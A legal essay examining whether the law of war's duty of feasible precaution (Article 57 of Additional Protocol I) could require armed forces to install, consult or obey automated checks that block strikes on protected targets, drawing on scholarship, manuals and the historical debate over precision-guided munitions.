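# Whether the laws of war's duty of feasible precaution could require machine vetoes

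## What Article 57 requires and what a machine veto is

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians and other victims of war, mainly in wars between states. Under the law of war, an army that strikes a military target may cause incidental harm, meaning death or injury to civilians or damage to their property, so long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Article 57 of the Protocol, headed "Precautions in attack", also requires the attacker to take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, even when it would not be excessive.

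A machine veto is an automated check that can stop or suspend an attack a human has ordered or approved, but cannot start one. Some lawyers and ethicists argue that once such a check is available and has been shown to reduce civilian harm, Article 57 obliges armed forces to use it, and perhaps to obey it when it blocks a strike. Others, relying on the same few lines of treaty text, reply that the law leaves the choice of technology to commanders, or that a machine veto shifts compliance from humans to a machine.

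In a hypothetical case, a commander approves an air strike on a building that the target file lists as an arms store. Before the aircraft releases its bomb, an automated check compares that morning's drone footage with the file and finds signs that the building is now a clinic: ambulances at the door, people carrying stretchers, and a red crescent on the roof. Nobody on the staff has noticed. The check may be right, or it may have mistaken delivery vans for ambulances. The enemy may also have painted the crescent to protect the weapons, which the Protocol forbids.

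### The article clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), who was a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that this is more than a preamble, though many readers take it for one because the wording is so general. He reasons that the later duties apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, while "military operations" also include troop movements, manoeuvres and deployments before any fighting. This wider scope matters for a machine veto because many decisions about it are made when no attack is under way, such as whether to install it, which maps to load and whether to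 leave it switched on. If any part of Article 57 applies directly to those decisions, it is probably paragraph 1, but someone would still have to show that they count as part of a military operation.

Paragraph 2(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and gives them three duties.

Under (i), they must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and that it is neither civilian nor under special protection. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An arms store easily meets this test, but a working clinic does not, and medical units also have special protection. Quéguiner reads the clause as requiring a force to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, and to look for more information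 if doubt remains, though no state has to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. He adds that the attacker must update the information when time passes between the decision and the attack. The file on the arms store may have been accurate when an analyst compiled it but out of date by the time of the attack.

In case of doubt, Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a school or a house, is not in military use. This presumption is of limited help here because the file and the check differ on what the building is normally used for.

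Under (ii), planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid incidental harm or at least minimise it. "Means" are weapons and "methods" are ways of using them. Quéguiner's examples are mostly about methods. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied territory at hours when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf war, commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges along their length, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. There is an old dispute over whether the clause can also oblige a commander to choose a precision-guided munition over a cheaper bomb, and much of the argument about vetoes draws on it. A check that runs on a planner's computer looks like a way of verifying targets, which puts it under (i). Building the same check into a missile makes the missile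 a different weapon, so (ii) applies as well.

Under (iii), the proportionality rule, planners must refrain from launching an attack if they expect incidental harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage". If the building turns out to be a clinic with patients upstairs and rockets in the basement, verification alone doesn't settle whether they may attack it. The planners also have to ask whether the clinic has lost its special protection through the enemy's use of it and, if it has, whether the expected harm to the patients would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the rockets.

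Paragraph 2(b) comes closest to describing a veto. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the incidental harm would be excessive. The drafters named those who plan or decide on an attack in 2(a) but nobody in 2(b), and Quéguiner reads the duty in 2(b) as binding people at every level, including the crew who carry out the strike. In his example, which is close to the clinic case, an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre sees a protective emblem on it. The crew must hold off, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If none comes, they must suspend the attack.

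He also cites two real cases from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military. They paused for more than twenty minutes while a slower aircraft checked, and called off the attack after a report of civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the other case, a pilot had released a guided weapon at a radar site when he noticed a church nearby, and he steered the weapon into the woods. So an attacker can sometimes comply with 2(b) after the weapon has left the aircraft.

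It remains unsettled whom 2(b) binds and what "apparent" means. On ratifying the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack (the declaration is reproduced in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). As for "apparent", if software detects a clinic and no human sees the result, it is hard to say that anything has become apparent to anyone. Something probably has if the warning reaches an officer who can stop the strike, although a warning from a system that is usually wrong might make very little apparent.

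The rest of Article 57 matters less here. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

In Article 57, "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose means and methods of attack, but not the proportionality rule or the duty to cancel an attack. Feasibility therefore limits how hard an attacker must work to find out about a clinic, but it doesn't permit the attacker to bomb the clinic after finding out.

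### What counts as feasible

The Protocol does not define "feasible". The usual definition comes from the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular weapons. Article 3(10) of its amended protocol on mines and booby-traps describes feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a 2021 law-review article on whether robots should refuse commands, Grimal and Pollard found almost identical wording in British, German, Australian and Canadian doctrine, and a slightly looser French version. Spain attached the same definition to its ratification. Belgium's version counts military considerations "as much as humanitarian ones".

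At the 1974–77 conference that drafted the Protocol, the US delegation also defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", but it mentioned only circumstances "relevant to the success of military operations" and left out humanitarian considerations. West Germany and Britain took nearly the same position at the time. Quéguiner recounts that Britain's version seemed to let belligerents put military interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified, and the US Department of Defense has since adopted the common wording in its Law of War Manual.

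Grimal and Pollard think the remaining variations in wording are arguably a matter of semantics. For most purposes that seems right, since "all circumstances" presumably always included humanitarian ones. But the emphasis could matter in a close case, such as whether to require a check that delays every strike by a few minutes. The older American wording mentions only the success of the operation, which the delay might harm, while the common wording also mentions humanitarian considerations, which would include the people the delay might save.

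What counts as feasible also depends on what a force has. When Algeria acceded, it read the duty as one to take measures feasible with the "information and means available at the time". A post on automation in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, goes further and argues that the meaning of "feasible" has itself evolved with new ways of gathering and synthesising data. The weaker reading is enough to start the argument about vetoes, because more measures can become practically possible without any change to the definition.

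### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge feasibility from the commander's position at the time, not with hindsight. The usual test is a standard of conduct: what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position, with the same time, resources and information. Quéguiner holds the state responsible for a negligent act, but not for a mistake that happens even though the attacker took every feasible precaution.

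States describe the relevant information in slightly different terms. The British declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to the decision-maker. Belgium includes whatever it was feasible for the commander to obtain. Austria's reservation makes the information "actually available" decisive. The difference could matter if an officer has an automated check but leaves it off, because its warning would have been reasonably available but not actually available. Even under Austria's wording, though, the officer would still have to explain why nobody had looked, because of the duty to verify.

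William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, discusses the same point about the American Manual in another post in the Lieber Institute's series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Manual refers to "available" information without the word "reasonably"; in his view, international law requires a decision-maker to consider everything relevant and reasonably available. He agrees with the Manual that the decision-maker needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is military, and that the law sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and the advantage the attack offers, so troops under fire can do less checking than staff planning a raid for the next day.

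Under this test, the commander who struck the clinic may have met the duty in full, even though patients died, if the newest imagery anyone could have obtained was a week old and showed crates and armed guards. It is much harder to argue that the commander met the duty if that morning's footage was on a server and software was available to compare it with the file.

### Whom the duty binds

States that have ratified the Protocol (174 by Boothby's count in 2023) owe these duties by treaty. Other states owe them under customary law, which binds all states because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which Grimal and Pollard cite, concluded that the duties of constant care and feasible precautions are customary in both wars between states and civil wars.

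The United States is the most important country that is not a party to the Protocol. It signed in 1977, but in 1987 President Reagan declined to seek ratification and called the Protocol "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019), a compilation by a US Air Force lawyer, nonetheless shows steady official support for the core of Article 57. Michael Matheson, a State Department legal adviser, endorsed the principle of taking all practicable precautions, considering both military and humanitarian factors. Harold Koh, a later legal adviser, wrote in 2009 that the clause on means and methods accurately states a fundamental principle of the law of war. Defense Department lawyers regarded constant care as already customary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found the whole article militarily acceptable except 2(b), the duty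 to cancel or suspend an attack, so the clause closest to a veto has the weakest American support.

The Manual's standard for the duty, as Richard quotes it, is "due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible". Just Security, a legal affairs site, criticised the original edition for leaving out the duty to verify targets. The 2023 revision has a section on that duty, and the US Department of Defense stressed when releasing the revision that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth has since abolished the military's "civilian environment teams", along with other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm, and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. These changes do not alter the customary rule, but they leave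 fewer people to catch by hand the sort of error that a veto would catch automatically.

### Three strengths of veto and three places to put them

Grimal and Pollard distinguish a machine veto from an autonomous weapon by what the machine may do unprompted. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select targets and apply force without further human instruction, while the system they describe can refuse an order to apply force. A pure veto can only refuse, so it can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a failure to block an attack that would unlawfully or mistakenly hit civilians, and a false block stops a lawful attack.

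Machine vetoes differ in how firmly they stop an attack. The weakest form of check is an advisory alert, which warns the human but lets the attack proceed, so it is not strictly a veto. An overridable block stops the attack until an authorised human deliberately lifts it. Nobody can lift a hard block during the attack. An override is a human decision to proceed after a warning or a block.

The check could sit in the software that planners use, in the firing chain between approval and release, or in the weapon.

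| Place | Advisory alert | Overridable block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | A warning appears beside the target's entry | The target goes no further until an authorised officer clears it | The target stays out of the attack plan, whatever anyone orders |
| Firing chain | The crew see a warning before release | The release stays locked until an authorised officer unlocks it | The release stays locked for the rest of the attack |
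| The weapon | The weapon signals a warning and flies on | The weapon holds off or turns away unless an operator orders it on | The weapon aborts and accepts no order to continue |

Planning software is the most familiar place for such a check, because armed forces already use decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend actions to the people who plan or approve attacks. A block at this stage is relatively easy to handle because the staff usually have time to send another drone or telephone someone who knows the street. But the information can become outdated again before the bomb falls. A check in the firing chain uses fresher information but leaves people only minutes or seconds to respond.

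A check in the weapon uses the latest and probably the best information about the target. Grimal and Pollard imagine a ballistic missile that reassesses its target before impact, finds a hospital beside it, and withdraws or destroys itself. Such a missile also raises the question of legal review under Article 36, the Protocol's rule on new weapons. An overridable block in a missile depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the block becomes a hard block or no block at all, depending on the default the designers chose.

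The same paper compares machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which pushes the nose down when a pilot has raised it dangerously high. It treats the system as a clear example of a machine correcting human error, but acknowledges that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

In the clinic case, an alert leaves the commander free to order another look or to bomb anyway. An overridable block stops the strike unless an authorised officer, having seen the warning, decides that the building is still an arms store. A hard block stops the strike even if the crescent on the roof is fake and the rockets inside are due to be fired that night.

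## The argument that armed forces must use a proven machine veto

The argument for a legal duty to use a machine veto has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions against incidental harm.
2. A strike that goes through the check can be expected to harm fewer civilians than the same strike without it.
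3. The force has the check at hand and can run it in the time available.
4. The military cost of running it is acceptable, including the cost of lawful attacks that it delays or stops by mistake.
5. So a force that omits the check breaches Article 57.

This is close to true by definition. Under premise 2 the check is a precaution, and under premises 3 and 4 it is feasible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise or hold that a measure can be optional even when it is useful, available and imposes little burden.

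### How well the premises hold

Few lawyers would dispute premise 1. The ICRC's online casebook lists feasible precautions among the basic rules on the conduct of hostilities. The harder question is whether the rule covers automated checks. The most useful discussion is in *Out of the Loop*, where Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, defend autonomous weapons against a proposed ban. They accept that an attacker using such a weapon must make full use of any sensors that would make identification more reliable, and may not rely on the weapon alone if some other means would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible. Their example is a drone that narrows down the enemy's location before the attacker launches the weapon.

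That reasoning applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous. If a commander must send a drone for a second look, the commander should presumably also have to run a program that compares the drone's footage with the target file.

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that software built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the software was inaccurate. It also warns that using such systems to speed up targeting encourages people to rely on unverified output. A pure veto cannot cause harm by generating targets, but it could do so indirectly if planners check less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The relevant comparison is therefore between the same staff working with and without the veto.

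Premise 3 limits the duty to forces that already have a check. Quéguiner reads Article 57 as not requiring any state to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, and presumably it doesn't require sophisticated software either. Awkwardly, the duty then falls most heavily on the best-equipped forces and gives a force that dislikes vetoes a reason not to buy one.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that feasibility requires an attacker to accept more risk for the sake of civilians only if a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would. The commander in their example doesn't have to send the drone if the gain in identification doesn't justify the risk of losing it, or if it could go after a more valuable target or spare more civilians elsewhere.

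Grimal and Pollard, who think that commanders will sometimes have to use AI, make a similar concession. They write in a footnote that less harm to civilians is not enough, by itself, to make any given weapon or tactic compulsory. They imagine a foot soldier with two grenades, one ordinary and one that can assess proportionality before it detonates. The soldier may want to throw the ordinary one now and keep the other for the more crowded district ahead, where it might save more lives.

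These arguments rest on scarcity, so they apply better to grenades than to software, which is not used up by checking a target. A veto built into a missile is as scarce as the missile, but a veto in planning software takes up only drone time, bandwidth and staff time. A few minutes' delay can matter a great deal to troops under fire, but it is a weaker excuse for skipping the check before a planned strike like the one on the clinic, especially if the attacker created the hurry. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot then use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions.

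False blocks are harder to answer, because each one prevents or delays a lawful attack. Schmitt and Thurnher read the clause on means and methods as a duty to choose the means likely to harm civilians least "without sacrificing military advantage". They say the law therefore forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less incidental harm, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. They do not state the reverse, but they object that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave attackers free to use more harmful human-controlled ones, which suggests that an attacker who had both would have to choose the less harmful one.

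The treaty requires "feasible" precautions, and the accepted definition of that word counts both humanitarian and military considerations, so a small loss of military advantage should not automatically outweigh a large saving of civilian life. The clause does not contain the words "without sacrificing military advantage". Taken strictly, they would rule out a duty to use almost any veto, since a check that sometimes blocks a lawful strike always sacrifices some advantage. Advocates of the veto can also rely on the duty to verify, for which Schmitt and Thurnher's own test is what a reasonable attacker would do.

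Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects this kind of weighing to depend less on judgement. Before an armed force can use AI to assess precautions, it has to turn "feasible" into numbers, such as the chance that a precaution will work and how much it will reduce surprise or endanger troops. In one of Vestner's examples, a force might treat a measure as not feasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts sharply with military constraints. He thinks armed forces will come to use the same numbers for attacks planned without AI, because a single standard is simpler for an organisation.

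If he is right, premise 4 becomes easier to test, because a force that wrote down its threshold would find it awkward to explain why it left out a check that met it. But he is predicting how armed forces will apply the law, and they would choose the numbers themselves. A force that wanted to avoid a precaution could set the threshold just above what the precaution achieves.

### Installing, consulting and obeying

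"Using" the check could mean installing it, consulting it or obeying it. Even if all four premises hold, the argument doesn't support these equally well.

Installing a machine veto is mostly the job of people who equip and organise armed forces, often years before any attack. Advocates would have to rely on the duty of constant care and show that it covers procurement decisions. They have an easier case against a force that already owns the software but hasn't loaded it onto its planners' computers.

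Consulting means that the planners of a particular strike run the check and read the result. The four premises support this duty best. It falls on the people named in paragraph 2(a) while they are verifying a target, and it leaves the decision with them.

A duty to obey the check would forbid planners to go ahead with a strike once the check had blocked it. The premises do not establish this duty, because they show only that civilians are better off, on average, if planners run the check and take account of what it finds. A commander who has seen the warning and has other evidence might protect civilians better still by sometimes overruling it.

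Grimal and Pollard treat using these machines and obeying them as a single requirement. They assert that future commanders "will have to" use machines of this kind as part of their duty to take precautions, and ultimately to "respect" the machines' decisions not to follow orders. In their view, using an alternative that causes greater civilian harm would breach the duty. They link use to obedience by arguing that a machine able to make additional assessments of a target must also be able to refuse an order. They compare it to a team on the ground that can see that the situation is manifestly different from the one imagined when the attack was ordered.

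The comparison supports consulting the machine, since no headquarters should ignore such a report, but it supports obeying the machine less strongly. Grimal and Pollard themselves say that the team might attack anyway because the target is so valuable, or that headquarters might pull the team out and order a precision strike instead. In both cases a human decides after hearing the objection.

The machine they have in mind is also far more advanced than a program that compares photographs. They call it an "embodied artificial intelligence" and suppose that future versions will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". Their "will have to" is a prediction about that machine, so it only indirectly supports a duty to use simpler checks.

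### Robot rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are instructions on when troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement", a sequence of tests that the machine would apply to an order. The machine would first authenticate the order, and three separate modules would then assess whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the attack is proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. A further stage would compare the order with other treaties, human rights law and national doctrine, and check for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.

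When an order fails a test, the machine responds in one of three ways. In "passive refusal" it reports its objection and lets the human give a similar order again, which falls somewhere between an advisory alert and an overridable block. In "active refusal" it rejects the order immediately but still accepts similar ones, so a determined officer can get past it, much as with an overridable block. In "preventative refusal" it also stops anyone from issuing similar orders, which is close to a hard block.

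The published flowchart contains a clear drafting error, which shows how exact such rules would have to be. At the proportionality stage, the question is whether the value of the target is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the answer "no" leads to refusal. A machine programmed with those words would leave civilian harm out of the comparison and refuse the attacks that passed the test.

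A deeper difficulty for a duty to obey is that the last set of tests includes policy as well as law. The machine might block an order because an aircraft has entered a no-fly zone or because of a local restriction. Grimal and Pollard count this as a strength, since a wider set of rules catches more mistakes. But Article 57 cannot oblige a commander to obey a veto based only on national policy. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly say that the limits programmers set for autonomous weapons resemble rules of engagement more than legal thresholds, and that armed forces can be expected to set them well inside what the law allows. A commander whose order was blocked would need to know which test it had failed.

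In one of the paper's four scenarios, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire on an aircraft that the radar has identified as an enemy. Authentication is easy because the pilot logged in at the start of the shift, and the machine confirms the target. It then assesses proportionality itself, and its result will nearly always match the pilot's. Occasionally, though, it may have information that the pilot has missed because of bad weather or a navigational error, such as a high risk to civilians below. It would then refuse, passively or actively, but the pilot could repeat the order. The combat may be too fast for the wider tests of law and policy. Grimal and Pollard accept that all this may slightly increase the danger to the pilot.

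In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was sending out an identification signal, and Grimal and Pollard think that a machine following their rules on the ship might have detected it and prevented the launch. This is a guess about a machine that did not exist, but it is a fair illustration of premise 2, because a check can help when the relevant information is available and people under pressure fail to use it.

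The paper's last scenario is an order to launch nuclear weapons. The paper concedes that preventative refusal, the strongest veto, looks like the natural choice here, but it settles for passive refusal as "a word of caution", partly on the expectation that strategic decisions will remain with humans. "Respecting" the machine's refusal therefore means only listening to it in the scenario where a wrong order would do the most damage.

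### A check that recognises only a few things

The machine in these scenarios has to assess proportionality, take national policy into account and infer human motives. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a machine with a much narrower task. They contrast it with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which they describe as the most advanced prototype of a fully ethical weapon. By their account, Arkin's governor uses formal logic to determine whether each lethal action a robot proposes is permissible under the laws of war, including proportionality, and the rules of engagement.

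Their own "minimally-just" design can only stop attacks. A human chooses the target and orders the strike, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects one of a few things that nobody may attack. These include protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender.

Galliott and Scholz think this narrowness makes the design more dependable. Engineers would hard-code the constraints, leaving the machine less to interpret. It would not have to balance conflicting interests, a task in which Galliott and Scholz expect complex machine logic to introduce fatal errors. It would also never take lethal action on its own initiative. They also doubted that neural networks could match human reasoning in open environments such as roads and war zones, or that a weapon could carry enough computing power for a more ambitious system. Those two doubts date from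 2018 and are probably much weaker now. The point about conflicting interests remains stronger, because even perfect image recognition gives a machine no way to weigh patients' lives against the value of destroying an arms store.

A narrow task simplifies the decisions the machine must make, but it must still recognize objects in images. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that the best image-recognition systems are neural networks and that people can fool them. In one experiment, markings that looked like ordinary wear caused a program to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign every time. Another team found no such errors with a system that located the sign before classifying it. If a veto can be fooled in this way, someone could prevent the weapon from recognizing a real red cross, or paint one that only the weapon would detect.

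The enemy might also paint a red cross on an arms store, as in the clinic case. They answer that a false emblem can be exposed by comparing sites with the Red Cross's own information. They also answer that the weapon is designed to react only to unexpected protected objects. If planners have already seen the emblem and judged it to be false, they record it in the target data, and the weapon continues its attack.

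This amounts to an override made in advance, and it works only against deception that the planners know about. Suppose the staff noticed the red crescent on the roof a week ago and concluded that it was a trick. The weapon would ignore it, which would be correct if they were right but disastrous if the building was a clinic. If the enemy instead painted the crescent last night, the planners don't know about it, and the weapon aborts even though the rockets are still in the basement. The design therefore protects only against things that planners have overlooked, not those they have seen and misjudged.

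Galliott and Scholz argue that developing such systems is ethically justified, and even call it a "moral imperative". This is a moral claim rather than an interpretation of Article 57, and the treaty rule they address is Article 36, on weapons reviews. Their work still supports premises 2 and 3 of the legal argument. They describe a check that could be built largely from existing technology, and they want the code and training images to be open to everyone, which would make the check available to countries that could not afford to develop their own.

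### Whether the commander must obey

Suppose the check in the clinic case blocks the strike. If a block always made it "apparent" that the target was protected, paragraph 2(b) would require the commander to cancel or suspend the attack, so a duty to consult the check would also be a duty to obey it.

The chance that a blocked target is really protected depends on how often the check is wrong and how rare protected targets are. When they are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false warnings. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 targets reaching this stage are protected, and that the check flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 warnings, or 15%, are then correct. If the check wrongly flagged just one of the 990 lawful targets, nine warnings in ten would be correct.

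A warning from the more accurate check would come close to making it apparent that the building is a clinic. A warning from the less accurate check would not, because it would raise the commander's estimated chance of bombing a clinic only from one in a hundred to about one in seven.

The Protocol has rules for this kind of uncertainty. The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) applies once the staff accept that the building is normally a clinic. If they still doubt whether there are rockets in the basement, they must presume that the building is not being used for military purposes.

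Article 50(1) similarly presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that this presumption applies to proportionality and precautions as well as to the choice of whom to attack. The warning can therefore change the legal position even if the building really is an arms store, because the commander may still have to include the people at the door with stretchers in the estimate of civilian harm.

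Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that there must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, which varies with the danger to the attacker's own forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. Vestner suggests that armed forces using AI will set a numerical threshold, such as 80% certainty. The less accurate check in the example leaves the commander 85% certain that the target is lawful, so the strike could go ahead under that rule. Many people would find a one-in-seven chance of hitting a clinic intolerable if the strike could wait an hour, so a single number is a poor substitute for Schmitt and Thurnher's test.

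It seems best, then, to treat a warning, or the absence of one, only as evidence, though a warning is sometimes very strong evidence. Grimal and Pollard doubt that a commander could meet the duty of precaution merely by deploying a machine that makes these assessments. If the machine's approval doesn't settle the matter, its refusal shouldn't automatically settle it either.

The warning may also bear on only part of the legal question. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the clinic case, the software has classified a building by its appearance. Whether a clinic with rockets in the basement has lost its protection is a matter of legal qualification, which a program that recognises crescents and stretchers cannot help to settle.

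The warning is still evidence, so a commander who has seen it must do everything feasible to verify the target again, for example by sending another drone or asking someone who knows the street. If the new footage shows soldiers unloading crates and no patients, the commander can lawfully lift the block. If nobody can take a second look and the strike can wait, it should wait. An override is hardest to defend when the commander has no new information and no reason to discount the warning, because the commander then has the doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. An overridable block fits these duties well because it forces a pause, requires someone to decide, and lets that person consider facts the software did not have.

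A hard block needs a different justification, since it will sometimes stop a strike that a well-informed commander could lawfully carry out. The best available justification is that the block is a rule adopted in advance. Armed forces already bind themselves this way when their rules of engagement forbid attacks the law would permit. They do so partly because people make worse decisions under pressure, whereas Grimal and Pollard's machine can refuse "without fear for its job".

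Whether such a rule protects civilians depends on how often the check is right when an officer has seen the warning and would have gone ahead anyway, not on how often it is right overall. A hard block mostly protects clinics if officers usually override out of haste, anger or attachment to the original plan, but it mostly protects arms stores if they usually override for good reasons. The case for a hard block is therefore strongest when the object is on a short list that the machine recognises very reliably, the strike can wait, and planners have had a chance to record any emblem they believe to be false.

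Even then, showing that Article 57 permits a hard block is much easier than showing that it requires one. An advocate of the duty would have to show that a block that can be overridden with a second officer's approval and a written reason would protect civilians noticeably less than a hard block. A hard block would also sometimes lead to civilian deaths, such as when it prevents a strike on a building that falsely displays a red crescent and has rockets in its basement aimed at a town.

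## The argument that the law leaves the choice of technology to commanders

One argument holds that Article 57 does not oblige anyone to use a machine veto, even if doing so would save civilian lives. On this reading, the article requires care but no particular equipment. It mentions no sensor or program, and it requires precautions in the "choice" of means and methods, which suggests that the people planning the attack make that choice. The word "feasible" lets them consider how scarce a tool is, how long it takes to use, how much it endangers their troops and whether they will need it more later.

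Military manuals give this reading some support. The British manual tells commanders to consider, among other things, the urgency of the situation, the weapons available and the risk each option poses to their own troops. The 2015 edition of the US Law of War Manual lists factors that cover almost any objection to a veto: the effect of a precaution on the mission, the risk to the force, the likely humanitarian benefit, the cost in "time, resources, or money", and whether the precaution would rule out other courses of action.

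Both passages appear in the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), the report of a study group of 26 lawyers. The group agrees that commanders may consider scarce resources and risk to troops, but it reads Article 57 as letting them skip a precaution only in exceptional cases. It also rejects expense as an excuse. In practice, the disagreement is largely about who must explain a skipped precaution. A commander relying on the American list could defend skipping the check as a reasonable judgement, whereas the study group would expect a specific reason, such as another unit's need for the only drone.

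### The dispute over guided bombs

Lawyers have had much the same argument about precision-guided munitions, which are bombs and missiles that steer themselves to an aim point. Markham and Schmitt (2013) describe how bombing became more accurate in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*. In the Second World War, about half the bombs from a B-17 landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, so destroying a small target took roughly 9,000 bombs. Laser guidance, introduced during the Vietnam War, let a single aircraft destroy such a target in one attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, television audiences watched cockpit video of bombs flying through doors and down chimneys, although only about 9% of the weapons used were guided.

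After those videos, dropping unguided bombs near houses began to look careless. *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage* (Lucas, 2003), a thesis by a US Air Force major, shows how the demands of human rights groups became stricter. After the Gulf War, Middle East Watch argued that attackers must always seek to avoid or minimise civilian casualties. By February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, its parent organisation, Human Rights Watch, wanted attackers to use only guided munitions in populated areas.

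Some lawyers went further and thought the law already required this. Stuart Belt's article *Missiles over Kosovo* (2000) claims in its subtitle that a customary rule requiring precision munitions in urban areas has emerged and is already in force. Markham and Schmitt cite Danielle Infeld's 1992 article on the Gulf War as making a similar claim. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Lucas quotes from it, that parties "are not required to use their most discriminating weaponry", since the most precise weapon does not always harm the fewest civilians.

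Custom depends on both what states do and what they accept as law. The use of guided weapons was certainly growing, but unevenly. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, puts their share of munitions at about a third in Kosovo in 1999, 65% in Afghanistan and 68% in Iraq in 2003. Yet in a 1996 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's chief weapons official, Paul Kaminski, said that guided munitions had made up over 90% of American ordnance in Bosnia. He also gave only 2% for the Gulf War, so these figures probably don't all count the same things. Over Kosovo, NATO used guided weapons almost exclusively in the first weeks, then brought in bombers with large numbers of unguided ones. This looks more like commanders choosing weapons to suit their stocks and conditions than like states obeying a rule.

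Showing that states thought they had a legal duty to use guided weapons is even harder. Lucas points out that armed forces buy these weapons mainly because they work. In Kosovo they were 35% of the weapons used against ground targets but accounted for 74% of the targets destroyed. An air force would want them even if no civilians were near its targets, so their popularity is weak evidence of what anyone thought the law required.

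Lucas also considers the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties under which custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. He thinks these ideas are too vague to require a particular type of weapon. He adds that the public reacts to pictures of dead civilians and not to the choice of bomb. That seems right, but it could equally suggest that the public would support whatever prevented the deaths.

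Under international law, a state can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. In a 2000 study that Lucas quotes, Matthew Waxman observed that the United States might want to object to a duty to use guided weapons in cities, but that its policy was already to use them there, which seemed to contradict such an objection. A year earlier, Charles Dunlap, a senior Air Force lawyer, had worried that the world might come to see every use of an unguided bomb as a deliberate decision to kill civilians, and that countries able to afford guided weapons might then become legally obliged to use them.

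Advocates of a machine veto have little to gain from arguing about customary law. If more than a decade of highly visible bombing did not clearly produce a rule about guided weapons, a rule about vetoes is much further off. They do better to rely on the text of Article 57, under which the duty depends on what was feasible in a particular attack.

### Why the sceptics rejected a blanket rule

Lucas gives practical reasons not to make guided weapons compulsory everywhere. Cloud covered Kosovo for about two-thirds of the 78-day campaign, and British aircraft could use their laser-guided bombs on only 24% of missions. A guided bomb that loses its guidance may land much further from the target than an unguided bomb dropped properly. The enemy may also jam the satellite signals that some bombs rely on.

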